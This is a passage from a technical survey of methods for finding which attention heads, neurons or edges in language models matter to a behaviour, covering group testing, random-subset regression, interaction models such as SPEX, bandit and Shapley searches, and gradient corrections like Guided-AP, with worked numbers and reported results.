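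One result can therefore eliminate many heads, as in group testing. But a useful head may fail to restore performance only because a head it works with is absent, and the algorithm would then discard the useful head too early. The score measures how well a simple classifier can read the right answer from the model's final activations, not whether the model gives that answer.

A method closer to binary splitting comes from steering, where researchers add a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Darm, Xie and Riccardi (2025), in *Inference-Time Intervention in Large Language Models for Reliable Requirement Verification*, used steering to make Llama-3.1-8B judge more reliably whether a spacecraft design meets a written requirement. The model has 32 layers of 32 heads, like the running example. They steered all the heads in one layer, and if the answers met their targets for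 precision and recall, they split the heads into halves and tested each half, repeating this for as long as the answers met the targets. Steering one to three heads was enough to change the model's behaviour significantly. When they also sampled several answers and took the most common one, precision was perfect on held-out examples. The search finds heads that researchers can use to control the behaviour, though the unsteered model may rely on different ones.

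Other researchers intervene on groups of heads without splitting them. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) proposes groups of heads with related activity, removes a whole group, and compares the damage with that from removing five matched groups of random heads. The same control would be useful in group testing, because it shows how much damage to expect from removing any group of that size. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) describes a search that suppresses a growing set of heads, adding at each step the head that causes the largest further drop in performance. The search stops after ten heads or when the added drop falls below 5% of the first. It accounts for joint effects, but it tests each remaining candidate separately at every step, so it doesn't save runs as group testing would.

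## Inferring effects from random subsets

Most group-testing schemes reduce each score to a yes or a no, and in the most efficient ones, each test depends on the results of earlier tests. Researchers can avoid both restrictions by patching a random subset of components in each run, keeping the numerical scores, and using statistics after all the runs to estimate how much each component contributed.

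The runs don't depend on one another, so a lab can do them all in parallel. Each run can also use a new prompt pair, which spreads the search over a whole task instead of a few examples. Like group testing, the method needs no gradients. Each run with a random subset gives some information about all the components, instead of just one as in an exact sweep.

### The Subsampling estimator

Kramár and colleagues call their version Subsampling. In each run it patches every component independently with probability p and records the joint effect of the patched set. The estimate for component c is a difference between two averages:

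Ê(c) = (average joint effect in runs that patch c) − (average joint effect in runs that don't)

The computer only has to store running totals for each component. These totals also give a confidence bound on the effects that a search has missed.

If effects are additive, a run that patches c has a joint effect of E(c) plus the effects of the other components in the subset. Those components appear equally often in runs that patch c and runs that don't. Subtracting the mean joint effect of the second group from that of the first therefore leaves E(c) on average. With a limited number of runs, the other effects don't cancel exactly, which causes the error.

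Another component j adds E(j) to a run with probability p and nothing otherwise, which has a variance of p(1 − p)E(j)². Write Q for the sum of E(j)² over all components except c. The variance of a single run, apart from c itself, is then p(1 − p)Q. About pm of the m runs patch c and (1 − p)m don't, so on one prompt pair

Var Ê(c) ≈ p(1 − p)Q / (pm) + p(1 − p)Q / ((1 − p)m) = Q/m

The probability p drops out. The error depends only on the number of runs and on the other components' squared effects.

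In the running example, suppose the eight important heads each have an effect of size 1 and the other 1,016 have none. A researcher reports every head whose estimate exceeds 0.5 in absolute value. Q is 8 for an unimportant head, so its estimate from 512 runs has a standard deviation of √(8/512) = 0.125, and the 0.5 threshold is four standard deviations from zero. The chance of misclassifying at least one of the 1,024 heads is then about 6%.

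This is half the 1,024 runs of an exact sweep and about seven times the 73 that Hwang's method needs. But Subsampling handles two cases that are difficult for group tests. Heads with opposite effects don't hide each other, because it estimates their average effects separately. Many weak effects also do little harm. If the 1,016 other heads each changed the score by 0.02, Q would rise only from 8 to 8.4.

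The saving disappears when many components matter or when a few have very large effects. With these effect sizes, the method needs 64 runs per important head, so 16 important heads take as many runs as the sweep. If one of the eight heads had an effect of 5 instead of 1, Q would be 32 and the method would need 2,048 runs, twice as many as the sweep.

### A fresh prompt for every run

Subsampling looks better when the goal is an average over many prompts. Suppose each important head's effect averages 1 but varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 0.5, independently of the other heads. With p = 1/2 and a new prompt pair for every run, reaching the same four-standard-deviation margin takes 768 runs. Measuring the important heads this precisely with an exact sweep would take 16 prompt pairs, or 16,384 runs.

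Every new pair also needs its own two unpatched runs, which reduces the saving. With these runs included, Subsampling takes 2,304 forward passes, about a seventh of the sweep's total.

Unlike Blocks and Hierarchical, Subsampling averages over prompts during the search. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend it for searching coarse components, such as whole layers at each token position, over many prompt pairs.

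### When components interact

The estimate changes its meaning if effects aren't additive. Suppose that each pair of components c and j adds an extra amount I(c, j) to the joint effect when a run patches both. Kramár and colleagues show that the expected estimate is then

E(c) + p Σⱼ I(c, j)

They want to recover the effect of patching c alone, so they treat the second term as a bias, which is small when p is small.

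For redundant components, though, the bias can be useful. Suppose two redundant heads, A and B, each have an effect of zero in an exact sweep, but patching both lowers the score by 1, so I(A, B) = −1. Subsampling with p = 1/2 gives each an expected estimate of −0.5, because half of the runs that patch A also patch B. With p = 0.02 the expected estimate is only −0.02, so the two heads would go unnoticed again.

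### Fitting all the effects together

In the variance formula, the other components' effects act as noise. But these effects are among the things the researcher wants to know, and a regression can estimate them all together. Let y(r) be the joint effect in run r, and let z(r, c) be 1 if the run patches c and 0 if it doesn't. Linear regression looks for weights w(c) such that

y(r) ≈ b + Σ w(c) z(r, c)

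Ordinary least squares has N + 1 unknowns here, so it needs at least N + 1 runs for a unique answer. For 1,024 heads, that is 1,025 runs, one more than the sweep.

LASSO, a form of regression for sparse problems, adds a penalty on the total size of the weights:

minimise Σᵣ (y(r) − b − Σ w(c) z(r, c))² + λ Σ |w(c)|

The penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, so LASSO can solve for more unknowns than there are runs. Suppose that only head 5 of seven matters, with an effect of −0.8. The first run patches heads 4, 5, 6 and 7, the second patches heads 2, 3, 6 and 7, and the third patches heads 1, 3, 5 and 7. The joint effects are −0.8, 0 and −0.8. Head 5 alone explains them, but so would heads 1 and 4 with effects of −0.8 each. The absolute values of the weights add up to 0.8 in the first case and 1.6 in the second, so with b fixed at zero and a very small λ, LASSO picks out head 5 from three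 runs.

LASSO needs on the order of k log N runs to find k heads among N. For masks with normally distributed entries and no noise, the theory gives a threshold of about 2k ln(N − k) runs, or about 110 for 8 heads among 1,024. Random patching behaves similarly, though the constant may differ.

Subsampling's budget also grows roughly as k log N if the important effects are all about the same size, since a longer list of components needs only a slightly wider margin. LASSO has a smaller constant. It also works better when the effects are unequal, because once the fit accounts for a very large effect, that effect no longer obscures the others.

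### Why 32 runs were enough for 98 sentences

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *CONTEXTCITE*, used this approach to find which sentences in a supplied document had led a model to give a particular answer. They removed random subsets of sentences, measured the probability of the original answer each time, and fitted LASSO to the log-odds. Log-odds suit a linear model better than probabilities, which cannot go below 0 or above 1.

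In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. ContextCite used 32 runs and attributed the answer mostly to two sentences. The effect of removing both was close to the sum of the effects of removing each alone. For k = 2 and N = 98, the formula above gives about 18 runs, so 32 were plausibly enough.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues attribute the k log N result to their control over the experiment. They remove each sentence independently with probability 1/2, so no two sentences consistently appear or disappear together. The result also requires the response to be close to linear and to depend on only a few sentences. They expect linearity to fail when several sentences contain the same information, since the answer then changes only if all of them are missing. When they divided text into words instead of sentences, the predictions became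 less accurate, possibly because an answer depends on more words than sentences and the words depend more on one another.

Both conditions are harder to meet inside a model. Backup heads are redundant in the same way as repeated sentences. A document with half its sentences missing is still fairly normal text, but a model with half its components patched may no longer perform the task at all, and most runs would then give similarly low scores.

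Patching fewer components per run keeps the model closer to normal but makes each run less informative. Noise with variance σ² in each score adds σ²/(mp(1 − p)) to the variance of a Subsampling estimate. The added variance is 4σ²/m at p = 0.5 and 41σ²/m at p = 0.025, so the smaller subsets need about ten times as many runs to average out the same noise.

Researchers can test the linear fit by setting aside some of the random runs and checking how well the weights predict them. This takes little compute and directly measures how much of the model's response to random patching the additive model captures.

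### COAR and the components of a network

*Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) applies regression to the parts of a network. Its method, COAR, sets the weights of a random fraction of the components to zero in each run, then fits a linear model by least squares. Each component is a row of a weight matrix or a block of ten rows, which is much smaller than an attention head.

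They tested the fitted weights on new random subsets. For both language models they had disabled 2.5% of the components in each run:

| | GPT-2, short stories | Phi-2, yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|---|
| Components | 64,512 | 55,552 |
| Runs used for the fit | 200,000 | 100,000 |
| Correlation, 1% disabled | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| Correlation, 2.5% disabled | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Correlation, 5% disabled | 0.83 | 0.58 |

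An additive model therefore predicts GPT-2's response to random damage quite well. For Phi-2, the correlation of 0.66 means the additive model explains about 44% of the variation. The rest could come from interactions between components or from errors in its estimated weights, since there were fewer than two runs per component.

Both fits used more runs than an exact sweep would have taken on the same example, about three times as many for GPT-2. If only 100 of GPT-2's components mattered and their effects were additive, the LASSO formula suggests about 2,200 runs might be enough. COAR does not demonstrate this saving, because its least-squares fit does not use sparsity.

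COAR does show that regression weights can predict joint effects better than single effects do. In an image classifier with 22,720 components, Shah and colleagues disabled random sets of 5% of the components and compared the real outcomes with two predictions. The sum of the exact single effects correlated with the outcomes at 0.34, and COAR's prediction at 0.65. COAR used 100,000 runs, but it still beat the single effects with 20,000, slightly fewer than it takes to measure each component's single effect. COAR probably predicts better because it measures each component while others are also disabled, so its weights include part of the interactions.

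The weights were also useful for changing a model. Shah and colleagues trained an image classifier on data with a planted trigger, a blue square that made it label images "airplane". COAR used ten pairs of images, with and without the square, to identify 25 components, about 1% of the total. Disabling them raised accuracy on images with the trigger from 37% to 84% and changed accuracy on other images by no more than one percentage point.

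### Writing the score as a sum over subsets

A linear model can absorb part of an interaction into its weights, but it cannot show which components interact. For that, the model needs terms for sets of components. A Fourier expansion provides one term F(T) for every possible set T:

E(S) = Σ_T (−1)^|S∩T| F(T)

Here S is the patched set, and |S∩T| is the number of T's members in S. Each term has a plus sign if this number is even and a minus sign if it is odd.

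For the redundant heads A and B, F(A) and F(B) are 0.25, while F(A, B) and the constant term are −0.25. If only A is patched, the sum is −0.25 − 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0. If both are patched, all four terms are −0.25 and the sum is −1, as it should be. With p = 1/2, Subsampling's expected estimate for a single component c is −2F(c), which gives the −0.5 found earlier for head A.

With N components, the expansion has 2ᴺ terms, far too many to estimate separately. Even estimating only the pairs is difficult, since 1,024 heads form 523,776 of them. The expansion is practical only if a small number of terms, mostly for small sets, account for nearly all of the variation. LASSO could then find these terms in principle, but it would need a list of every candidate set.

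### SPEX

In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) avoided that list by choosing the subsets according to a code. They applied this method to words and sentences in a prompt, but the mathematics is the same for components.

1. Choose a family of 256 related subsets and measure the score for each. A small Fourier transform of these scores sorts all the terms into 256 bins and gives the sum of the terms in each bin. If few terms are large, many bins contain only one large term.
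2. Repeat the measurements with a fixed group of components switched in every subset, from patched to unpatched or the reverse. A term changes sign if the group contains an odd number of its members.
3. Use several such groups. The pattern of sign changes identifies the members of the large term in a bin, much as the three runs identified head 5. SPEX takes the groups from an error-correcting code, so a few wrong signs don't spoil the result.
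4. Subtract the identified terms from the other bins that contain them. This leaves more bins with a single large term, and the process continues.

SPEX sorts terms into bins in three different ways. With the settings Kang and colleagues chose, it takes about 3 × 256 × 5 × log₂ N runs for N components, where the 5 allows for interactions among up to five components. For 1,024 components, that is 38,400 runs, and doubling the number of components adds only 3,840. All the runs can happen in parallel.

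The simplest example in the SPEX paper is the film review "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score words separately gave positive scores to both "never" and "fails", while SPEX identified the pair as an interaction. On long inputs, SPEX predicted the model's output under random masking up to 20% better than methods that ignore interactions.

### ProxySPEX

Tens of thousands of runs per prompt is a lot for a large model. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number about tenfold by using another regularity. They found that large interactions are usually hierarchical, meaning that if the term for A, B and C is large, the terms for smaller sets such as A and B tend to be large too. In a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, they removed one member at a time from the sets with the largest terms, and more than 80% of the resulting sets also had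 terms among the largest.

ProxySPEX goes back to plain random subsets and fits gradient-boosted trees to the scores. These are small decision trees added one at a time, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. A tree that splits on head A and then on head B in the same branch represents an interaction between them. An exact formula converts the fitted trees into Fourier terms, and about 200 terms were enough to preserve prediction accuracy in the two tasks.

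Trees depend on the hierarchy because they grow greedily. A tree is likely to split on A first only if A makes some difference by itself across the random subsets. The redundant heads do, since F(A) and F(B) are as large as F(A, B). But if two components affected the score only through their joint term, a tree would be unlikely to split on either one first. In simulations with such interactions, the trees did poorly.

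### Attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct

Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using MMLU's 231 high-school US history questions. They searched three groups of three layers (1–3, 14–16 and 30–32), with 96 heads per group.

For each group, they drew 5,000 random subsets of heads to keep. They set the outputs of the other heads to zero, scaled up the remaining outputs in each layer to compensate, and recorded the model's accuracy on 120 questions. They then fitted ProxySPEX and LASSO to these results, used each fit to choose which heads to keep, and tested the pruned models on the other 111 questions.

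The models pruned with ProxySPEX were more accurate than those pruned with LASSO in all three groups and at all three levels of pruning. They were also more accurate than the best of 5,000 random subsets of the same size. Because both methods used the same data, the advantage probably comes from including interactions in ProxySPEX. Interactions accounted for more of the variation in deeper layers, especially interactions between heads in the same layer. The size of the advantage is less certain, since one question changes the test accuracy by 0.9 percentage points.

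The search used 5,000 evaluations, or about two and a half hours on one H100 GPU. Removing each of the 96 heads once would take 96 evaluations and under three minutes, and testing every pair would take 4,560 evaluations. The additional runs provide information about interactions, including those among three or more heads. They also show how heads behave when many others are missing, as in a heavily pruned model.

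Testing random subsets compares better with testing every pair as the number of heads grows. In their experiments on text, Butler and colleagues used up to 8N log₂ N subsets, which for 96 heads is almost exactly the 5,000 they drew. For all 1,024 heads, the same rule gives about 82,000 subsets, which is 80 times the number of single heads but less than a sixth of the number of pairs. Testing them would take about 39 hours on one GPU at the speed they measured.

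## Deciding which components to measure exactly

Gradient estimates cover every component but can be badly wrong, and exact runs correct them one component at a time. Verification takes most of the runs in such a search, so the choice of which components to verify affects the total compute far more than the estimates do. An exact run is most useful where the estimate is wrong in a way that would change the researcher's conclusion. A researcher who could predict where that happens would get nearly all the benefit of measuring every component exactly, with a small share of the runs.

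### Largest estimates first

The simplest rule is to patch components in decreasing order of their absolute estimates until the budget runs out. Finding the K largest effects takes K runs per prompt pair if the ranking is perfect. Otherwise, the search must continue until it reaches the most underestimated of those K components. Reaching the IOI head that attribution patching ranked 27th takes 2,700 runs on 100 pairs. The curvature correction that moved it up to 12th cuts this to 1,200 runs.

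*Weight Patching* (2026) applies a similar rule to interventions on a model's weights. It runs exact tests on all heads when that is computationally feasible. For neurons, it ranks them with a gradient estimate and runs exact tests only on the top-ranked ones.

Verifying the largest estimates first has two weaknesses. It uses runs on components that are certain to be important, and it tests them on every prompt pair even when a few pairs would be enough. Kramár and colleagues tried a method called Iterative that reduces the second kind of waste and needs no gradients. It patches every unverified component on one new prompt pair, ranks the components by their average effect so far, fully verifies the leaders, and repeats. For 1,024 heads and 100 pairs, the first round takes 1,024 runs for the ranking and about 990 to finish measuring the top ten heads. If the important heads have large effects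 on most prompts, those 2,000 runs could find all eight. But Iterative needed more compute than attribution patching in their tests.

### Sampling near the cut-off

Iterative is a simple case of a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. Here each component is a machine, and patching it on a new prompt pair gives one noisy estimate of its average effect. The aim is to find the k components with the largest average effects in as few samples as possible.

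Bandit methods keep a confidence interval for each component. If a component's effect varies between prompts with standard deviation σ, an interval of four standard errors on each side after n samples is

average ± 4σ/√n

Suppose the cut-off lies halfway between the k-th and (k+1)-th largest effects, and a component's true average is a distance Δ from it. The interval will typically exclude the cut-off once n exceeds 16σ²/Δ². With σ = 0.5, this takes 16 samples at a distance of 0.5 and 400 at a distance of 0.1. The total number of samples therefore depends on the sum of 1/Δ² over all components, and a few components very close to the cut-off can account for most of it. *The Simulator* (2017) gives bounds containing similar sums for a method that stops when the lowest lower bound among the current top k is above the highest upper bound among the rest. *Multiple Identifications in Multi-Armed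 Bandits* (2012) instead works in stages, accepting components that are clearly in the top k and rejecting those that clearly are not.

Suppose seven of 1,024 heads have an average effect of 1, the eighth has 0.3, the ninth has 0.1, and the rest have none. The cut-off for k = 8 is 0.2. Separating the eighth from the ninth takes 400 samples of each, so sampling every head that many times would take 409,600 runs. If sampling stops for each head once its interval no longer includes the cut-off, the total is about 102,000 runs, nearly all of them spent ruling out heads with no effect. Those heads probably vary much less between prompts than the important ones do. If their σ is 0.05, ten samples each would be plenty, and the total would fall to about 11,000.

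Bandits have no noise to average out on a single prompt pair, because patching a component twice gives the same result. A bandit without prior estimates also has to sample every component at least once. In the Chinchilla example, which counts each neuron separately at every token position, that takes 2.7 billion runs, the same as a full sweep of one pair, so gradient estimates would have to shorten the list of components first.

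### Neuron Shapley

The best-known bandit search for parts of a neural network comes from image classification. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, scored the filters of two image classifiers by their Shapley values. A filter is a unit that detects one visual pattern, and its Shapley value is its average contribution to performance when filters join the network in random order:

φ(c) = average of [V(S ∪ {c}) − V(S)]

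where S is the set of filters that come before c, and V is the accuracy of the network with only the given filters working. If either of two redundant filters is enough for a task worth 1 point, whichever comes first contributes 1 and the other contributes 0. Each gets a Shapley value of 0.5, whereas removing either one alone would show no effect.

Exact Shapley values need an exponential number of runs, so the algorithm samples:

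1. Put all the filters in a random order and remove them one at a time, replacing each with its average output.
2. Record how much accuracy falls at each removal. Once the network has practically stopped working, skip the rest and count their contributions as zero.
3. Update each filter's average and confidence interval.
4. Repeat with new orders, but measure only the filters whose interval contains the k-th largest average. Stop when none is left, allowing for a small tolerance.

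With k = 100 on a network of 2,976 filters, step 4 reduced the number of samples to 8.7% of what uniform sampling needed. Most of those samples went to filters whose values were close to the 100th filter's. This is partly a result of the rule itself. The 100th filter's interval always contains its own average, so the algorithm has to keep sampling that filter until the interval is as narrow as the tolerance, which Ghorbani and Zou set at 0.0001.

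Skipping the rest of each order in step 2 reduced the computation by about another factor of ten. Even so, scoring the 17,216 filters of the larger network, Inception-v3, took 21 hours on 100 machines. Removing the top 20 filters cut its accuracy from 74% to 8%, while removing 20 random filters did not change it.

### Bandits on language models

Held and Yang (2022), in *Shapley Head Pruning*, applied the algorithm to the 144 attention heads of XLM-R, a multilingual language model. They wanted to find heads that harm performance in a given language, so they stopped sampling a head once its interval lay entirely above zero. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, they removed four to nine heads per language, and accuracy rose significantly in 12 of 15 languages. Fekete and Bjerva (2024), in *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*,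 used a similar stopping rule to find the heads responsible for 67 grammatical constructions in BERT and RoBERTa, two older models.

Both studies use a cautious interval, the empirical Bernstein bound. After t samples with standard deviation σ, its half-width is

σ√(2 ln(3/δ)/t) + 3R ln(3/δ)/t

where R is the range of possible values and δ is the allowed chance of error. With their settings of R = 1 and δ = 0.1, the second term is 10.2/t. A head that raised accuracy by exactly one percentage point in every sample would therefore need more than 1,000 samples before the bound excluded zero. Ghorbani and Zou also found such bounds pessimistic, since their estimates were accurate well before the intervals said so.

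Ameen and Vadera (2026), in *Damage-Aware Bandit Pruning for Vision and Language Transformers*, used bandits on GPT-2, OPT, Pythia and Qwen2.5 to find heads and groups of neurons that a model can lose with little damage. They removed one head or group at a time, so each test took earlier removals into account. Their bandits usually did less damage than a greedy search, but only six of the 28 comparisons that the paper highlights remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

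Ameen and Vadera compare each masked run with an unmasked run on the same text, which removes noise that both runs share. Using the same prompts also helps separate two components near the cut-off. Suppose two heads' effects each have a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompts and a correlation of 0.8. Testing the heads on different prompts gives the difference between their effects a variance of 0.5. Testing them on the same prompts reduces it to 0.1, so the same precision takes a fifth as many samples. Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification*, show that such correlations matter for finding the top k but not for the average error of all the estimates. In their experiments, the methods that estimated all Shapley values best were not always the best at picking the top k.

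These language-model studies mostly looked for units to remove or scored small sets of heads, so they do not show how well a bandit algorithm would find a circuit in a large model.

### Guided-AP on one prompt

A bandit algorithm updates its estimate for a component only by measuring it. Guided-AP, the method in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, also uses each exact run to update its estimates for components it has not measured. This is possible because the errors of attribution patching on one prompt often have the same sign.

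With a budget of 256 exact runs for the neurons of one layer, the method works as follows:

1. Estimate every neuron's effect with attribution patching.
2. Sort the neurons by the size of their estimates, divide them into eight equal groups, and draw eight neurons at random from each.
3. Patch these 64 pilot neurons exactly, and take the median of their errors (exact effect minus estimate).
4. Spend the other 192 runs on the largest estimates outside the pilot.
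5. Use the exact effects of all 256 measured neurons, and add the median error to every other estimate.

Suppose five unmeasured neurons have errors of −0.04, −0.03, −0.03, −0.02 and +0.01, for a total absolute error of 0.13. If the median error in the pilot is −0.03, the correction leaves absolute errors of 0.01, 0, 0, 0.01 and 0.04, which total 0.06. The fifth estimate gets worse, but the total falls by more than half. The median also prevents a few huge errors in the pilot from distorting the correction. On Gemma-2-9B, using the mean instead reduced the gain on IOI from 17% to 5%.

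The pilot uses runs that could have verified 64 more of the largest estimates. By the paper's first theorem, the pilot is worthwhile when the error removed by the best possible shift exceeds the sum of the error added by only approximating that shift and the error that the 64 verifications would have removed. The best shift removes a lot of error when the errors share a sign, and approximating it adds little error when they cluster tightly. A pilot of 64 is enough to put its median between the 33rd and 67th percentiles of all the errors with at least 95% probability. In the Gemma experiments, the pilot's shift achieved 96–97% of the best shift's benefit.

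Zhang, Zheng and Wang compared Guided-AP with spending the same running time on verifying the largest estimates. The table gives the reduction in average error per neuron, over three layers of each model:

| Model | Neurons per layer | IOI | Factual completion | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 14,336 | 17.4% | 26.2% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17,408 | 24.0% | 12.3% | 10.9% |
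| Qwen3-32B | 25,600 | 17.3% | 17.5% | 13.7% |

On Qwen3-32B, 256 runs cover only 1% of a layer's neurons. The IOI figure comes from only ten prompts. The gains are also somewhat sensitive to rounding. Recomputing the reference effects with a more precise final step gave reductions of 10–23% on Gemma and 8–14% on Qwen3-32B.

The correction needs a representative pilot. When the median error came from the 256 largest estimates instead, the correction made the remaining estimates worse in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled the average error on Gemma's IOI task.

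Guided-AP improved the estimates of effect sizes, mostly for neurons that would never be shortlisted. It did not find important neurons that verification had missed, and on Gemma both methods already identified the ten largest effects almost perfectly. The errors of plain attribution patching were also small. On a subset of the Gemma prompts, they added up to 1.4–1.8% of the total size of the effects, and Guided-AP reduced this to 0.7–1.2%. The improvement matters to a researcher adding up many small effects, because errors with the same sign accumulate. If 14,000 estimates are each too high by 0.0001, their sum is too high by 1.4.

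Whether Guided-AP saves time depends on the accuracy required. It took 2.1 seconds per layer to bring the total error on Gemma's IOI task below 1%, while verification took 16.4 seconds. On subject–verb agreement, verifying 32 neurons met the same target in 0.4 seconds, a third of the time Guided-AP needed. On factual completion, Guided-AP missed the target. Guided-AP was faster and more accurate than corrections based on Hessian-vector products.

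### Reusing errors on later prompts

Attribution patching may make the same kind of error on a component from one prompt to the next. Zhang, Zheng and Wang tested this on the attention heads of Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They made 1,600 exact measurements on 50 calibration prompts for each model and task, then used the errors to predict which heads would need verification on new prompts.

The next table compares this with verifying the largest estimates. It assumes an analysis of 10,000 prompts, with the calibration included in the compute for both methods:

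| Task | Qwen3-8B, 16 runs per prompt | Qwen3-8B, 128 runs | Qwen2.5-7B, 16 runs | Qwen2.5-7B, 128 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 12% less error | 7% less | 29% more | 12% less |
| Factual completion | 20% more | 2% less | 18% more | 2% more |
| Subject–verb agreement | 3% less | 4% less | 2% less | 3% less |

On factual completion, learned selection did worse than simple verification at 16 runs per prompt because the largest estimates there already had the largest errors. A variant that learned from the curvature of the score did better with 128 runs, cutting the error on factual completion by 31–35%. Where learning helped at 16 runs per prompt, the two versions needed between 1,900 and 24,000 prompts to save as much compute as calibration had used. For an analysis of 100 prompts, simple verification was always better.

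The calibration errors can also correct the estimate of a head's average effect over many prompts, without any exact runs on the new prompts. The researcher averages the head's gradient estimates and adds the head's average calibration error. On factual completion, this cut the error of the averages by 75% on Qwen3-8B and 79% on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with uncorrected attribution patching. Where the correction helped, it saved as much compute as the calibration had used after about 500 to 2,700 prompts.

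On the IOI task with Qwen2.5-7B, however, the correction raised the error by 52%. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice as large. Zhang, Zheng and Wang suspect selection bias, because they had measured heads on the calibration prompts where the estimates were largest, and the errors on those prompts may not be typical. Measuring each head on randomly chosen prompts would avoid this bias but use more runs on unimportant heads.

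### Filtering edges before learning masks

Gradient estimates can also narrow a search for a whole circuit. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair et al., 2025) first scores every edge with edge attribution patching and discards those with very low scores. It then runs Edge Pruning, the learned-mask method, on the remaining edges, using the scores to set the masks' starting values. Filtering first reduces the space that mask training, the compute-intensive step, has to search.

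They tested the hybrid on IOI in GPT-2 small, with each method removing about 94% of the edges on the same type of GPU:

| Method | Time | Accuracy | Logit difference | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 4 s | 0.698 | 3.13 | not given |
| Edge Pruning | 2,921 s | 0.772 | 3.48 | 0.190 |
| Hybrid | 1,579 s | 0.759 | 3.42 | 0.188 |

The hybrid took 46% less time than Edge Pruning and lost little accuracy. It also kept four heads that steer attention away from the repeated name, some of which edge attribution patching dropped when it had to remove 94% of the edges alone. These heads work with others and score low individually, so a loose first filter is needed to keep them. A stricter filter would leave less for the second stage to search but could permanently discard these heads. Gu and colleagues did not tune this threshold, and they tested only one task on one small model.

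## Which methods find the important components at lowest cost

The best evidence supports using gradient estimates, followed by exact checks, to rank components by their individual effects. The evidence is more mixed on how to find a small set of components that reproduces a behaviour, and few comparisons give each method the same amount of compute.

### Counting runs until the top components turn up

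The AtP* paper appears to be the only study that compares one-at-a-time patching, Blocks, Hierarchical, Subsampling and gradient estimates on the same components. Kramár and colleagues counted the forward passes each method needs to find and verify the K components with the largest true effects. This count includes the passes used to estimate the effects, plus an exact run for each component in the method's ranking, starting from the top, until all K are found.

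An oracle that knew the true order would need exactly K forward passes to find the top K components. Suppose a method spends 20 passes on its estimates and ranks the last of the top ten components 80th. Testing its list down to that component takes another 80 passes, for a total of 100, ten times the oracle's. To get a single figure for each method, these ratios were averaged with a weight of 1/K, so that values of K from 1 to 10 count about as much as those from 10 to 100.

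The single figure can be misleading for GradDrop, which adds 36 backward passes on Pythia-12B, equivalent to about 72 forward passes. These extra passes make GradDrop look inefficient for small K, even on prompts where it later finds components that the plain gradient misses.

Kramár and colleagues tested four Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They used three individual prompt pairs: a question about which country Barcelona is in, an IOI sentence, and two unrelated passages from a large collection of training text. Pythia-12B has 36 layers, each with 40 heads and 20,480 neurons. The Barcelona prompt has seven tokens, so counting each neuron once per token gives about 5.2 million neurons to search. The IOI prompt has 15 tokens, so counting each head's query, key, value and output separately at each token gives 86,400 attention components.

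### Why gradients beat grouping on a single prompt

The Blocks, Hierarchical and Subsampling methods needed fewer runs than patching components in random order. Attribution patching needed even fewer, and AtP* improved on it.

For the IOI prompt, finding the top ten of 86,400 components by testing them in random order takes about 78,500 runs on average. Blocks first tests 1,440 blocks of 60 components, one run each. If the ten important components are in ten different blocks, and those blocks have clearly larger effects than the rest, searching them takes another 600 runs. The total is 2,040, almost 40 times fewer than with random order. Attribution patching needs only about four forward passes for its estimates, so testing components in the order it ranks them would still match Blocks even if one of the ten came 2,000th.

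The difference is larger for neurons. The largest blocks in the study held 250 components, so Blocks needed more than 20,600 runs to cover 5.2 million neurons before it had verified any of them.

The Hierarchical method avoids most of that initial computation. Kramár and colleagues divided each block into three, because finding one important component among N takes B log_B N runs when each block is divided into B parts, and this number is smallest when B is close to 2.7. For 5.2 million neurons, this is about 42 runs if every other neuron has no effect. Even in that ideal case, finding ten neurons could take around 420 runs, while an accurate gradient ranking would need about 14.

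If anything, the study favoured the grouping methods. Kramár and colleagues tried several block sizes, numbers of levels and patching probabilities, and kept the settings that needed the least compute on average. They could do this only because they already knew the true effects. Attribution patching has no such settings to tune.

During tuning, subsampling worked best when each run patched only 1% or 3% of the components, and higher proportions consistently did worse. If effects were additive, the proportion would make no difference on a single prompt pair. The savings calculated for regression on random subsets when each run patches half the components are therefore probably too optimistic for language models.

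Gradients were only somewhat less effective on the two unrelated passages. Kramár and colleagues take this as tentative evidence that attribution patching does not require closely matched prompts or an especially clear circuit.

They also relaxed the target from finding all of the top K components to finding 90% of them. They found that AtP* badly misranks only a small minority of components, but even one of these can greatly increase the compute needed to find all K.

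### Many prompts, and the limits of the study

Kramár and colleagues also measured average effects over two sets of prompts, one with 120 IOI pairs built from six names and the other with 100 pairs that call for "a" or "an" before an object. Attribution patching again did well, especially with the softmax repair for attention components.

Subsampling becomes more competitive here because each of its runs can use a different prompt pair. On the IOI set, verifying one component takes 120 runs, so 12,000 runs with random subsets take as much compute as verifying 100 components.

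The results apply to small components. The researchers did not test whole layers, but they suggest trying Blocks or Subsampling on them because they expect gradients to do worse there. AtP* also looked notably worse on IOI when the researchers restored clean activations instead of inserting corrupted ones, and they had no satisfactory explanation.

The study also takes exact single effects as the truth, so a method loses nothing by missing a backup head.

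### How MIB scores a whole circuit

The MIB benchmark, by Mueller and colleagues, instead tests whether the selected components work together. Its four tasks are IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and ARC, a set of school science questions with an easy and a challenge version. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The benchmark leaves out tasks that a model does badly, so it covers 11 combinations of model and task.

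Each method supplies circuits of several sizes. If C_k is its circuit with a share k of the model's edges, and f is faithfulness, the two scores are

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

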